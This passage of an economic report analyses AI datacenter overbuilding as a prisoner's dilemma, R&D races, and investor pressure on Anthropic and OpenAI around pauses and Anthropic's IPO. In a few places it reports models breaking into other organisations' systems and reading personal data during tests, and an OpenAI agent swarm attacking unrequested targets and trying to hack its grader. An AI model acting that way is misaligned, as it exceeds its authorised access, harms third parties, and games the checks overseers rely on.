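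The economist Daron Acemoglu estimated in 2024 that AI would raise productivity across the economy by only about 0.7% over ten years. Even Wachter and Wachter's moderate scenario has AI adding about 5% to GDP by around 2030. Acemoglu based his estimate on the tasks AI could do at the time, so it may already be too low. But if he is closer to right, the hyperscalers have overbuilt badly. Wachter and Wachter acknowledge that the boom does not yet appear in productivity data, and write that if it never does, the buildout will be "the largest misallocation of capital in history".

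## Why do companies keep spending when repayment is uncertain?

Companies can overbuild even if their managers all judge AI correctly. Each company's return depends on what its rivals build, so building can be its best choice even when every company would earn more if they all built less.

### A game with two companies

Suppose two companies must each decide whether to build a large AI datacenter without knowing what the other will do. The table uses invented numbers to show one company's profit or loss in billions of dollars.

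| | Rival builds | Rival stays out |
|---|---|---|
| Company builds | −10 | +40 |
| Company stays out | −20 | +10 |

If the rival builds, the company loses $10 billion by building too and $20 billion by staying out, because its customers leave. If the rival stays out, the company gains $40 billion by building and $10 billion by staying out. Building is therefore the better choice whatever the rival does. The rival faces the same choice, so both build and each loses $10 billion, although each would have gained $10 billion if neither had built.

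Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Each company would build even if it knew the other's plans, so better information would not stop the spending. The companies also can't easily agree to hold back, because antitrust law generally forbids competitors to limit capacity together, and each would profit by breaking the agreement.

Suppose a company loses nothing by staying out while its rival builds, so the −20 in the table becomes zero. Staying out is now better than losing $10 billion if the rival builds, but building is still better if the rival stays out. The stable outcomes are the two in which exactly one company builds. A company that is unsure about its rival should build only if it thinks the rival is less than 75% likely to build. At exactly 75%, both choices have an expected profit of $2.5 billion.

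In this case, both companies could build only if at least one misjudged the other. Building is a company's best choice whatever the other does only if staying out costs more than the $10 billion each loses when both build.

### How much would a company lose by staying out?

The first version of the game fits AI developers well, because a developer that stopped investing would probably lose most of its business. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in early 2026 that a developer that never trained another model would fall behind and have no demand.

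This explanation also fits cloud providers, though the evidence is weaker. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said in October 2026 that customers who spend more on AI also buy more of Amazon's ordinary cloud services (Fitzgerald, 2026, *Follow the CAPEX*). If so, a provider without enough AI capacity could lose ordinary business too. But no large provider has stayed out of AI, so nobody has observed how much business it would lose.

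*Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (2026) describes this spending as "partly defensive" and warns that it can still destroy value. For example, a company that spends $10 billion to avoid losing $20 billion has made a good decision, but it earns no new revenue from the spending, and its shareholders are still poorer than before the race began.

Alphabet has a different business to defend, Google Search. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) reports that Search revenue grew 19% in the first quarter of 2026, 17% in the second and 12% in the third, and that investors fear AI is taking over some of what people used to search for. Search still brought in $63.4 billion in the third quarter, so Alphabet could lose a great deal by falling behind in AI. However, growth slowed while Alphabet was spending more than ever, so the spending does not guarantee that it will keep that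 revenue.

Meta has the least obvious reason to build on this scale, because it has no large cloud business. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, says that AI is improving its existing products, which earn money mainly from advertising. But Meta's models still trailed those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in July 2026, despite well over $100 billion of spending commitments, according to *Mark Zuckerberg’s Pivot to AI Is Blowing Up in His Face Spectacularly* (Tangermann, 2026). The game leaves out the possibility that a company pays to build and customers still choose a competitor.

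### Apple's restraint

Apple is the clearest example of a large technology company that has stayed out of the heavy spending on AI. MacDailyNews' *Apple’s capital-light AI strategy propels free cash flow to $136.1 billion* (2026) reports that in the year to September 2026, Apple's capital expenditure fell from $12.7 billion to $9 billion, less than 2% of its revenue, while its free cash flow rose 38% to $136.1 billion. Over about the same twelve months, the combined free cash flow of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta fell 70% to $62.4 billion, by Fitzgerald's count.

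Apple increased research and development spending by 32% to $45.8 billion, part of it for AI models and custom chips. It runs some AI on customers' devices and relies on partners for some of the rest. According to Fintool's summary of a 2025 earnings call, Apple uses both its own datacenters and other companies'.

So far, Apple looks like the company in the second version of the game, which loses nothing by staying out. But Apple sells phones and computers, and its customers can usually get more AI computing without giving up their iPhones. By contrast, an Amazon cloud customer who needs AI chips might have to move to Microsoft.

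Apple's approach also depends on other companies building capacity it can rent. If they overbuild, Apple may be able to rent more cheaply. But their demand for memory chips has raised Apple's costs. Apple raised the prices of Macs and iPads in June 2026, and Tim Cook, its chief executive at the time, called the rise in memory prices a "100-year flood" (quoted in Oreskovic, 2026, *Tim Cook signed off on his final Apple earnings call*).

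Apple's restraint may be only partly strategic, since the company has struggled to develop its own models. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (Yu, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) scored large American companies on how deeply they use AI, based on their annual reports. Since 2023, Apple has been the only one of the seven largest technology companies not to receive the top score. Despite one excellent year of cash flow, Apple could still lose out years from now if AI assistants replace much of what people do on phones.

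Most companies don't face this dilemma. Yu and colleagues found that fewer than six of the 510 companies they studied spent heavily on capital, and that companies using AI more deeply did not spend more on capital overall. A bank or a retailer can rent what it needs instead of building it. The pressure to build falls on the few companies that sell AI, sell computing, or fear that AI will replace their main product.

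### Research races with one winner

Companies can also waste money when they compete to invent something. *Uncertainty, Industrial Structure, and the Speed of R&D* (Dasgupta and Stiglitz, 1980) showed that competition in research can push innovation beyond the level that is best for society. Companies may do research too quickly while taking too few risks. A monopolist may also find it profitable to get ahead of potential competitors to keep its monopoly.

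A simplified example shows how too many companies can enter a race. Suppose the first company to succeed wins $100 billion and the others win nothing. Each company spends $15 billion and has a 50% chance of success. If several succeed, each is equally likely to be first.

| Number of labs | Chance that at least one succeeds | Expected prize per lab, $ billion | Expected prize added by the last lab, $ billion |
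|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| 2 | 75% | 37.5 | 25.0 |
| 3 | 87.5% | 29.2 | 12.5 |
| 6 | 98.4% | 16.4 | 1.6 |
| 7 | 99.2% | 14.2 | 0.8 |

Investors as a group would profit most from two labs, which would spend $30 billion to earn an expected $75 billion. A third lab adds only $12.5 billion to the expected total, less than the $15 billion it costs. It still enters because it can expect to win $29.2 billion for itself, mostly by reducing the other two labs' chances. Labs keep entering until six are spending $90 billion to earn an expected $98 billion, which cuts the group's expected profit from $45 billion to about $8 billion.

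*On the Direction of Innovation* explains the general problem. Companies enter a patent race until the average value of entering falls to the cost of entry, even though the last entrant adds less value than that average.

Some duplication is useful because at least one lab is more likely to succeed when several try. *Rivalry and the Excessive Allocation of Resources to Research* accepts this but finds that competition can still produce too much duplication. This can happen even if each company does less research than society would want, because too many companies take part.

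The example also leaves out the benefit to customers. If the invention were worth $300 billion to society but the winner still received only $100 billion, four labs would be best. Six would be justified only if the invention were worth about $960 billion. A race can therefore lose money for shareholders and still benefit everyone else, as the telecom companies' spending on fiber did.

### Does AI have one winner?

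These results apply most strongly when one company takes nearly the whole market, and so far no AI developer has come close. The lead can still change within months. Anthropic's revenue passed OpenAI's in the second quarter of 2026, even after a rough adjustment for their different accounting.

Cheap open models make it harder for any company to keep a permanent lead. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) cites a Stanford finding that the gap between the leading closed models and those anyone can download narrowed substantially on several benchmarks in 2024. The best open models are still some months behind, but that may be close enough for customers who don't need the best model. Most of Anthropic's business customers pay by usage and can switch.

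Amodei also doubts that AI will become a monopoly. He told Patel that monopolies such as Facebook come from network effects, where each new user makes the service more valuable to the others. He expects AI to resemble cloud computing, with three or four companies protected by the high cost of entry. A newcomer would have to risk perhaps $100 billion, and the added competition would lower profits for every company, including the newcomer.

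He thinks profits in such a market would be moderate but not zero, and refers to the Cournot model, a standard model in economics. In its simplest version, identical companies each choose how much to sell. Three companies together make 75% as much profit as a monopolist would, and four make 64%.

That result assumes companies limit how much they offer. If they have built far more capacity than customers want, each can gain by cutting its price, as long as the price still covers running costs. The others then have to follow. Overbuilding could therefore eliminate the profits that were supposed to repay the investment. Amodei responds that models differ more than cloud services do, so customers will not always choose the cheapest.

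Patel objected that a developer's margin depends on how much better its model is than the alternatives, and that improvements in AI methods spread unusually fast. If he is right, a developer doesn't need to finish first, but it has to keep spending on research to maintain its margin.

AI that speeds up AI research could change this by letting the leader pull further ahead, but it could also help followers catch up. Amodei said that if AI models can build other models, that ability might spread through the whole economy and leave no company with lasting protection from competitors.

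### Building as an option on a larger market

A company that builds a datacenter now gets land, a grid connection, experienced staff and customers, which let it expand quickly if demand takes off. This gives the company an option, meaning a right to do something later without an obligation to do it, so the project can be worthwhile even if it will probably lose money.

Suppose a company spends $10 billion on a first stage. If AI demand becomes huge, which has a 20% chance of happening, the company can spend another $50 billion to build capacity worth $150 billion, a gain of $100 billion. The other 80% of the time, it stops and loses its $10 billion. The option to expand is worth 20% of $100 billion, or $20 billion, so the expected profit is $10 billion after paying for the first stage.

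If the company instead commits the whole $60 billion at the start, it has a 20% chance of owning something worth $150 billion. The expected value is $30 billion, which leaves an expected loss of $30 billion. The argument depends on the company being able to stop, so it is a much stronger case for building in stages than for signing long contracts with no exit.

Anthropic can end its contract with SpaceX early, so the contract works somewhat like an option, but Anthropic's minimum payments to Google and Amazon do not work this way. Land and grid connections can preserve a company's chance to expand for decades, while chips lose most of their value in a few years. If demand comes later than that, the company has to buy new chips.

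According to Fitzgerald, Alphabet had $924 billion of future purchase commitments at the end of September 2026, plus $152 billion of leases that had not begun and other obligations. In March the comparable figures were $332 billion and $76 billion. Some of the increase is probably for TPU systems that Alphabet will sell to others. Even so, Alphabet can cancel less of its future spending than it could in March, unless many of these contracts allow it to leave.

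Waiting is also costly, because Amodei says it takes a year or two to build or reserve a datacenter. Wachter and Wachter include this delay in their model, in which companies must choose how much capital to own before they know whether AI's productivity will jump. If p is the chance of a 2.7-fold jump in the next year, the capital they want is multiplied by:

[(1 − p) + p × 2.7^(2/3)]^(3/2)

In the basic version of the model, even a 10% chance of a jump raises the capital companies want by 14%, and a 25% chance raises it by 37%. Companies can therefore have good reason to build for a market that may never appear. But this version assumes they can freely reduce their capital if the jump doesn't come, which the owner of an idle datacenter can't do.

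### What executives say about the risks

Zuckerberg said in September 2025 that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, but that building too slowly was the greater risk. He argued that if superintelligence became possible in three years and Meta had planned for five, Meta would be unprepared for the most important technology of the period. He told investors the next month that in the worst case Meta would slow new construction for a while as its needs caught up with what it had already built. That would work for buildings, but the chips would keep losing value while Meta waited.

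Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in July 2024 that the risk of underinvesting was "dramatically greater" than the risk of overinvesting. He reasoned that Alphabet could find other uses for spare capacity. That argument was more convincing when Alphabet was spending $53 billion a year than it is at about $200 billion, because search, YouTube and ordinary cloud services can use only a limited amount of capacity. In November 2025 he told the BBC that the boom had "elements of irrationality" and that no company, including Alphabet, would be immune if it collapsed.

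In October 2026, Jassy defended Amazon's spending as "a once in a lifetime opportunity". He said spreading the investment over 25 years might be more convenient, but that this was not the opportunity Amazon had. Amazon believes its cloud division can grow more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028, and reach $1 trillion in yearly revenue within five to ten years.

Zuckerberg and Pichai both describe the first version of the game, in which a company loses more by staying out than by overbuilding. Neither has published an estimate of the loss from staying out, and both have already committed so much that they have reason to present the decision as unavoidable.

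Amodei has described the opposite risk, buying too much compute, in the most detail. Anthropic's annualized revenue was about $10 billion at the start of 2026 and had been growing tenfold a year. At that rate, it would reach $100 billion at the end of 2026 and $1 trillion at the end of 2027. With fivefold growth, it would reach only $250 billion by the end of 2027. Anthropic would have to order the compute to support its revenue well in advance. Amodei said that if it committed to $1 trillion of compute a year and revenue came to $800 billion, nothing could save it from bankruptcy.

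He also gave Patel a simplified example of a developer that spends $100 billion a year on compute. It spends half serving customers, which brings in $150 billion, and half on research, leaving a $50 billion profit. The table extends his example to other levels of demand, in billions of dollars.

| Demand compared with forecast | Revenue | Compute for customers | Compute left for research | Profit |
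|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 75 | 25 | 75 | −25 |
| Two-thirds | 100 | 33 | 67 | 0 |
| As forecast | 150 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| One-third higher | 200 | 67 | 33 | 100 |

The developer's revenue can fall up to a third short of its plan before it loses money. How comfortable that margin is depends on how fast the developer expected to grow. If it planned for revenue to double in a year, a seven-month delay would leave revenue a third short. If it planned for tenfold growth, a delay of about two months would be enough.

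Anthropic's revenue grew 47% in the third quarter of 2026, a pace that would multiply revenue by about 4.7 over a full year. That is close to the slower-growth scenario Amodei warned about. But after the first year, Anthropic's compute bill will average about $117 billion a year through 2030, far below the $1 trillion a year of compute he refused to buy, so slower growth would not necessarily ruin the company.

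Patel asked why Amodei did not buy far more compute if he expected AI equal to a "country of geniuses" within a few years. Amodei replied that he was fairly confident about the technology but much less sure how soon customers would pay for it. He said revenue in the trillions might follow one or two years later, or conceivably five. So someone who expects AGI soon can still have good reason to limit spending.

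Fortune (2026) reported that he accused some unnamed competitors of "YOLOing", or making huge commitments without working out the risks. This helped him present Anthropic as the more careful company, but his arithmetic applies to any developer that has to buy computing capacity before it knows how many customers it will have.

### How shareholders reacted in 2026

The four largest spenders raised their combined capital spending plans for 2026 from at least $640 billion in January to $720–740 billion in October, by Fitzgerald's count. Their share prices often fell when they reported results. The table combines his figures with those of Chittum, Oreskovic, Tangermann and Moadel (2026), in *Meta Falls 3% as Higher AI Spending Outlook Overshadows Earnings Beat*.

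| Company and month | Plan for 2026 capex | Share price | Other news |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet, July | Raised to $195–205 billion | Down 7% | First negative free cash flow |
| Meta, July | Minimum raised from $125 billion to $130 billion | Down more than 11% in five days | Revenue up 28% |
| Meta, October | Minimum raised to $135 billion | Down 3% | Earnings above forecasts |
| Alphabet, October | Unchanged | Down almost 13% | Results below forecasts, slower search growth |
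| Amazon, October | Unchanged at $220 billion | Down about 7% after hours | Results below forecasts |
| Microsoft, October | Cut from $175 billion to $170 billion | Up about 4% after hours | Results above forecasts |

The best evidence that shareholders disliked the extra spending is that Meta's shares fell in October despite good earnings. Alphabet's shares had the largest fall, also in October, but its plan for 2026 had not changed, so disappointing results probably mattered more than spending. Microsoft's cut reflected late deliveries of capacity from other companies, and Microsoft's results were good, so the cut does not show that shareholders reward restraint.

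These reactions cast doubt on another explanation for the spending. sergey quotes the technology analyst Ben Thompson, who argued that chief executives have to invest in AI whether or not it pays off, or they will be fired. That may have been true earlier in the boom, but in 2026 Apple's shares had risen 23% by the end of July, and Oreskovic reports that investors had come to appreciate that the company had stayed out of the spending race.

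Falling share prices have not made the companies spend less. Meta raised its minimum planned spending again three months after the July fall, and Alphabet and Amazon both plan to spend considerably more in 2027. Zuckerberg controls a majority of Meta's votes, so its other shareholders can sell their shares but cannot replace him.

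## Does the money make companies pursue AGI faster?

The largest spenders kept raising their datacenter budgets in 2026 even when shareholders sold their shares. But a datacenter can run chatbots and advertising systems as well as train new models, so a bigger budget does not necessarily mean faster progress toward AGI. A company under pressure to repay its investors could race to build AGI, or it could cut research and sell more of what it already has.

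Money can speed up research in two ways. It lets a company buy more chips and hire more researchers, so the company can do more at once. OpenAI, for example, spent more than its revenue on research and development in 2025, which it could not have done without investors. Money also brings obligations to suppliers, shareholders and staff, which may keep managers from slowing down when they think they should. People usually mean this second effect when they talk about financial pressure, and it is much harder to demonstrate.

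### Which came first, the goal or the money?

Investors did not give DeepMind or OpenAI the goal of building AGI. DeepMind's founders set out to build general AI in 2010, four years before Google bought the company. OpenAI started as a nonprofit in 2015 and published its AGI charter more than a year before Microsoft invested its first $1 billion. OpenAI's goal created its need for money. In 2019, when it set up a company that could accept investment, it said it would have to spend billions of dollars on computing and staff.

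Some founders also had motives other than profit. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that he joined the field in 2014 because he thought AI would become the best way to speed up medical research. In *The Depth-Psychology of Dario’s Precalculatedly Abortive “AI Slowdown”*, Goertzel (2026), a longtime AGI researcher, writes that Elon Musk took up AGI after a 2014 book on the dangers of superintelligence alarmed him. Goertzel thinks Musk wanted to control as much of the technology as he could. If so, fear of what others might build can start a race even without investors.

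Reverse causation, in which the goal of AGI leads to the investment, fits these pioneers better than the companies that followed them. Mark Zuckerberg, for example, announced in January 2024 that Meta aimed to build general intelligence, more than a year after ChatGPT had shown how many people would use such products.

A laboratory's early goal of building AGI is also weak evidence of its pace. Even if a laboratory might otherwise pursue AGI for decades, investors could shorten that time or make the laboratory less willing to stop for safety work. The useful evidence comes from times when a company's stated wish to be careful conflicted with its need for money.

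### How finance could speed up research

**Compute bills.** Anthropic owes $70.7 billion for compute in the year to September 2027, so six weeks of compute costs about $8 billion whether or not it trains anything. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that if Anthropic fails to meet some obligations, it could default on others, have to repay debts early and lose access to compute.

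Managers in that position have a strong reason to keep the machines generating revenue. They could do that by serving customers with existing models, so a fixed bill pushes a developer toward AGI only if better models are the best way to bring in revenue. Anthropic thinks they are, and told investors that its success depends in large part on developing the best frontier models.

OpenAI expects to keep using up cash for years, so it will have to raise money from investors repeatedly. Releasing a successful model just before a share sale can increase the share price, which lets the company sell fewer shares for the same amount of money. This is mainly a reason to hurry releases, and a developer can release a finished model earlier without speeding up the underlying research.

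**Staff who own shares.** An employee whose Anthropic stock was worth $2 million at the listing price had about $3 million on December 4. That employee may have a financial reason not to argue for a long pause, which could lower the value of their shares. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes tension between employees who joined for the safety mission and others who hope to gain from the listing.

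Wealth can also have the opposite effect, because people with savings can afford to resign. Jacob Coxon, who left Anthropic over safety concerns, spoke to more than 100 protesters outside its headquarters on the day its shares began trading. Cases like his are not enough to tell whether owning shares changes what most researchers advise.

Of the ways money could push companies to pursue AGI faster, investors punishing a lagging model has the most direct evidence. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. Within about two weeks, some prospective investors were reconsidering whether Anthropic still led in business AI, according to *Anthropic considers releasing new AI model ahead of IPO, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times. Astra accounted for about 13% of the business AI spending tracked by the expense platform Ramp, compared with 8% for Anthropic's Claude Fable.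 On OpenRouter, a service that connects developers to many models, users spent more on OpenAI's models than on Anthropic's for the first time in more than two and a half years.

Other investors were less worried, because large companies take a long time to change suppliers. Many also expected the lead to keep moving between developers, which would make one bad month less important but keep every developer under constant pressure.

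### How finance could slow research down

Investors who want profits sooner may prefer a developer to spend less on new models. The Straits Times reports that Anthropic's managers discussed how to balance investment in new models against profitability, because rising interest rates had made investors care more about when profits would arrive. Albergotti (2026) suggests in the Semafor column *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models* that spending billions on a race to build the biggest models may not be the best sales pitch.

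OpenAI has grown recently partly by cutting prices and offering agents to businesses, and it has added advertising to ChatGPT. Engineers who work on advertising are not working on AGI, but the revenue can pay for research later. Products therefore delay AGI only if they take people and chips that the company cannot replace.

Cahn argued in 2025 that the rush of money could make AGI less likely over the next ten to twenty years. He gave three reasons:

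- Large pay offers draw researchers out of doctoral programs.
- Incentives inside the companies reward results within one to three years.
- Corporate politics favors popular ideas over the unusual ones that breakthroughs often need.

If AGI requires a new scientific idea, concentrating on larger language models could delay it. He also believed that progress from larger models was tapering off, and events since then have weakened his case. In September 2026, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors.

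#### What an accident would cost shareholders

Investors also have a financial reason to want caution. In early December they valued Anthropic at about $2.3 trillion. If rushing a model added one percentage point to the chance of an accident that would halve that value, the expected loss to shareholders would be about $11 billion, more than Anthropic's compute bill for six weeks.

This incentive is too weak for the worst accidents, because shareholders can lose only what their shares are worth. If an accident caused $10 trillion of damage, Anthropic's owners would bear less than a quarter of it. Insurance might not cover the rest. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Anthropic's warning that a catastrophe may be more than any single insurer can cover, and potentially more than "the insurance industry in the aggregate" can.

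Small accidents have not deterred investors so far. Anthropic disclosed in its prospectus that four of its models had broken into other organizations' systems during security tests. In one case, a model used a password it had found to gain administrator access, changed settings and read someone's personal information. Investors still ordered nearly seven times as many shares as Anthropic offered.

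### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic is the best test case for 2026 because its leaders called for slower progress in the same months they sold shares to the public.

In September 2023, when investors valued Anthropic at around $4 billion, it promised to pause development if its models advanced faster than its ability to keep them safe. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* reports that the company dropped that promise in February 2026 and replaced it with published safety goals, and that it grades its own progress on them. According to the newsletter Memorandum, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that pausing while less careful developers continued would change who leads without making the world safer.

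The change shows that a voluntary promise did not last as the company grew. It is weaker evidence of investors' influence, because the reason Kaplan gave was competition. Someone who cared only about safety could make the same argument, as could someone protecting the company's sales.

In June, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic warned that AI might soon improve itself with little human involvement. They reported that Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase, and that engineers were producing about eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025 (Fortune (2026)). The company proposed a global mechanism for slowing or pausing AI, in which all the leading laboratories would have to take part and show credibly that they had slowed. *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself*, published by Scientific American, quotes the mathematician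 Noah Giansiracusa, who doubted that the proposal was genuine and thought Amodei wanted to "keep going full speed ahead".

### The September essay and the model that followed

On September 12, 2026, Amodei wrote that developers "must slow the pace" at which they improve AI models. He accepted that commercial incentives can start a race to the bottom and make the risks worse. Two developments had persuaded him: recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build more capable ones; and an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face and other targets nobody had asked them to attack. The agents also tried to hack the system that was grading them.

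He proposed three steps:

1. Each developer gives outside evaluators, such as the research group METR, the same kind of access as employees. Anthropic committed to this immediately.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

According to Goertzel, Sam Altman and Musk quickly backed the essay, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, backed it more cautiously, and the White House pushed back. Anthropic's unilateral step makes its conduct more visible but does not require it to slow down. Karpf (2026), a critic of the technology industry, objected in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Amodei was very concerned about the risks but "*not concerned enough to delay the Anthropic IPO*".

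One week after the essay, The Straits Times reported that Anthropic was considering a new model to counter Astra's momentum before its expected listing. Three unnamed sources described the discussions, and one said the company was still evaluating the model's safety.

This is good evidence that competition and the coming share sale were factors in a release decision. It does not show that Anthropic cut its safety tests short, or that Amodei was insincere. His essay said pacing did not mean halting training or technical progress. Releasing an existing model is also different from training a more capable one, although revenue from the release may help pay for the next model.

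Amodei replied to critics in October by listing decisions that had lost Anthropic business. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model for four months and turned away companies under Chinese control. These examples count against the idea that Anthropic always puts revenue first. They are weaker evidence about the pace of research, because a developer can use a model internally while keeping it from customers.

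### What Anthropic told investors

Mowshowitz reads the October prospectus as showing that Anthropic's business plan depends on using AI to build better AI. He also found that the company would accept embedded evaluators but would not limit the pace of frontier AI development on its own, because it thought measures other than embedded evaluators would work only if the whole industry adopted them.

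Anthropic's prospectus shows the link between finance and faster research most clearly, because it presents a technology that Amodei wants to limit as something the business needs. Mills reports that the company also warned that models' capabilities may "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures. Anthropic's models increasingly do its research, including safety research. If those models were misaligned, meaning they pursued goals their developers did not intend, they could undermine the research meant to detect this.

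Companies list every risk they can think of in a prospectus, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warnings don't show how likely Anthropic thinks each risk is. Anthropic's strategy of building AI that improves AI also predates the listing. It may be pursuing that strategy because investors expect growth, because it fears less careful rivals, or because its researchers have always wanted to build such AI. Readers can't tell these motives apart from its statements to investors alone.

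### The training delay of November 30

Eleven days after the listing, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first large stage of building a model, when it learns from enormous amounts of data. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to guard against theft of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the decision and that the delay could be extended.

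Anthropic also moved some of its model-building staff to safety and security work. Dozens of technical employees had already moved, and *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in research on improving later models.

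The delay shows that a listed developer with enormous compute bills can postpone a major training run on its own, which Anthropic had seemed to rule out a month earlier. But the delay came when Anthropic could best afford it, because the company had just raised about $118 billion and did not need another share sale soon. It is not known whether Anthropic would have done the same before the listing, or would do so while short of cash.

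Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement, so investors do not always punish a delay. The rise is poor evidence that they welcomed this one, because buyers may have been responding to rumors over the weekend that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in using AI to defeat encryption.

#### How much did the delay slow AI?

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic were three months ahead of its nearest rival, a six-week delay could shrink its lead by almost half.

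The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, estimated the effect on AI itself. The table gives the median estimates from *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026). The second milestone is close to AGI as defined at the start of this report.

| Measure | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
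|---|---|---|
| Waiting period of 60–90 days for new models, as Amodei proposes for law | about 2 months | 3.5–5 months |
| Waiting period of 14 days, kept up throughout the rapid advance | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| Six-week pretraining delay | 2–3 days until "dangerous capabilities" arrive | Not estimated separately |

The pretraining delay has so little effect because research continues during those six weeks. Researchers can still test ideas on smaller models and may start the large run with better methods than they would have had in November. Lifland thinks the model understates the delay slightly. The ranges around all the medians are wide. The estimate for 60–90 days also generously assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to an AI model.

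Amodei and Lifland can both be right, because a company that slows down can lose much of its lead while delaying the technology by only days. A developer that slows down alone therefore bears most of the loss and gives the world little extra time. That supports Kaplan's argument for acting together, but it also means the November delay is only a small test of whether Anthropic would give up something important.

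### OpenAI's proposal for shared limits

The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that, also on November 30, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. To pass each limit, a developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards. OpenAI suggested measuring ability by perplexity, which is based on how well a model predicts text.

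Kaplan responded four days later in Anthropic's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published the company's figures and offered to work together, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. Developers could also avoid the limit by relying more on reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding successful attempts at tasks. This training can make a model much better at paid work without improving its text prediction, so the limit might restrain research but not the most profitable improvements.

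Two fierce competitors asked for common limits in the same week, which fits the investment game if each feels unable to stop alone but would gain if both stopped. But asking for limits doesn't commit either company to them, and neither has agreed to a binding one. A limit might also help whichever developer is behind, because it would hold back the leader while the others caught up.

Altman said in September 2026 that OpenAI would not go public that year, because concerns about AI safety made it a bad time to list. That decision reduced the company's exposure to investors, but OpenAI still needs outside money because it loses more than a dollar for each dollar of revenue.

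### Can public-benefit status protect a company from its investors?

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company affects, and its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. The directors can therefore choose a safer but less profitable course without breaching their duty to shareholders.

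The law allows that choice but does not require it. Under Delaware law, only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue over how directors strike the balance, so someone harmed by an AI system could not sue to enforce this duty. The stated purpose also includes developing advanced AI, which gives directors a reason to continue as well as to be careful. A company can also give up the status. CNBC reported in 2025 that Musk's xAI had done so.

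Anthropic has a second safeguard, the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Its trustees have no financial stake in the company and can elect and remove a majority of the board. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, an essay on what could make Anthropic delay a training run, considers five possible checks: the company's safety policy, customers, compute suppliers, public shareholders and the trust. It treats only the trust as a serious candidate.

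Mowshowitz is less hopeful. He thinks the founders and employees can together overrule the trust, and that the trustees seem well suited to ordinary corporate governance but not to judging AI safety. Employees receive shares, so some of the people who can overrule the disinterested trustees would gain from a higher share price.

### Does founder control help?

Anthropic's seven founders hold a special share that carries 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters. Outside investors therefore cannot outvote the founders on these matters, even if they own most of the company. In *Anthropic's Dario Amodei can't always have his way*, Olson (2026) complains that the company wants Wall Street's money without giving investors much say.

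This arrangement made the November delay easier, since nobody could threaten to vote Amodei out. But it also protects founders who want to move faster. Zuckerberg has similar control of Meta and has used it to spend more on AI than many shareholders would like. Amodei considers a halt "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

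Voting control also doesn't stop investors from selling. A lower share price makes the next funding round more expensive and employees' shares worth less, which may lead some employees to join a competitor. Voting control offers more protection to a company with plenty of cash, as Anthropic has now, than to one that must soon raise more.

Amodei argues that market forces can also favor safety. When someone joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, which then often become more interested in that practice. He calls this a race to the top, and says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts that the hiring effect is real. But he points out that Anthropic must stay near the front to have this influence, which pushes its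 rivals to move faster too. Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai add that Anthropic's reputation for safety strengthens its market position. That may make caution more profitable, but only when customers and recruits can see it.

### Agreements between developers

If every leading developer slowed down at once, none would fall behind the others, and each could spend less on competing. Amodei thinks a coordinated slowdown could allow an extra year or two for safety research without companies losing their commercial advantage.

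The first obstacle is antitrust law, which exists because competitors who agree to hold back usually harm their customers. An agreement to delay better models could keep prices high as well as protect people. Amodei accepts that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and would need government support.

Developers would also have to check on one another. Embedded evaluators could see whether a company had secretly started a training run, and Amodei compares them with supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf objects that bank supervisors are effective because the government can impose serious penalties. An evaluator who can only publish a report might embarrass a company that depends on its reputation, but would have much less power over one that does not.

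An agreement among today's leading companies to slow down would leave out others, including Chinese developers of open models. The more the members slowed, the more customers these outsiders could win, so the financial pressure on members to break the agreement would be greatest when it was slowing them the most.

### Regulation

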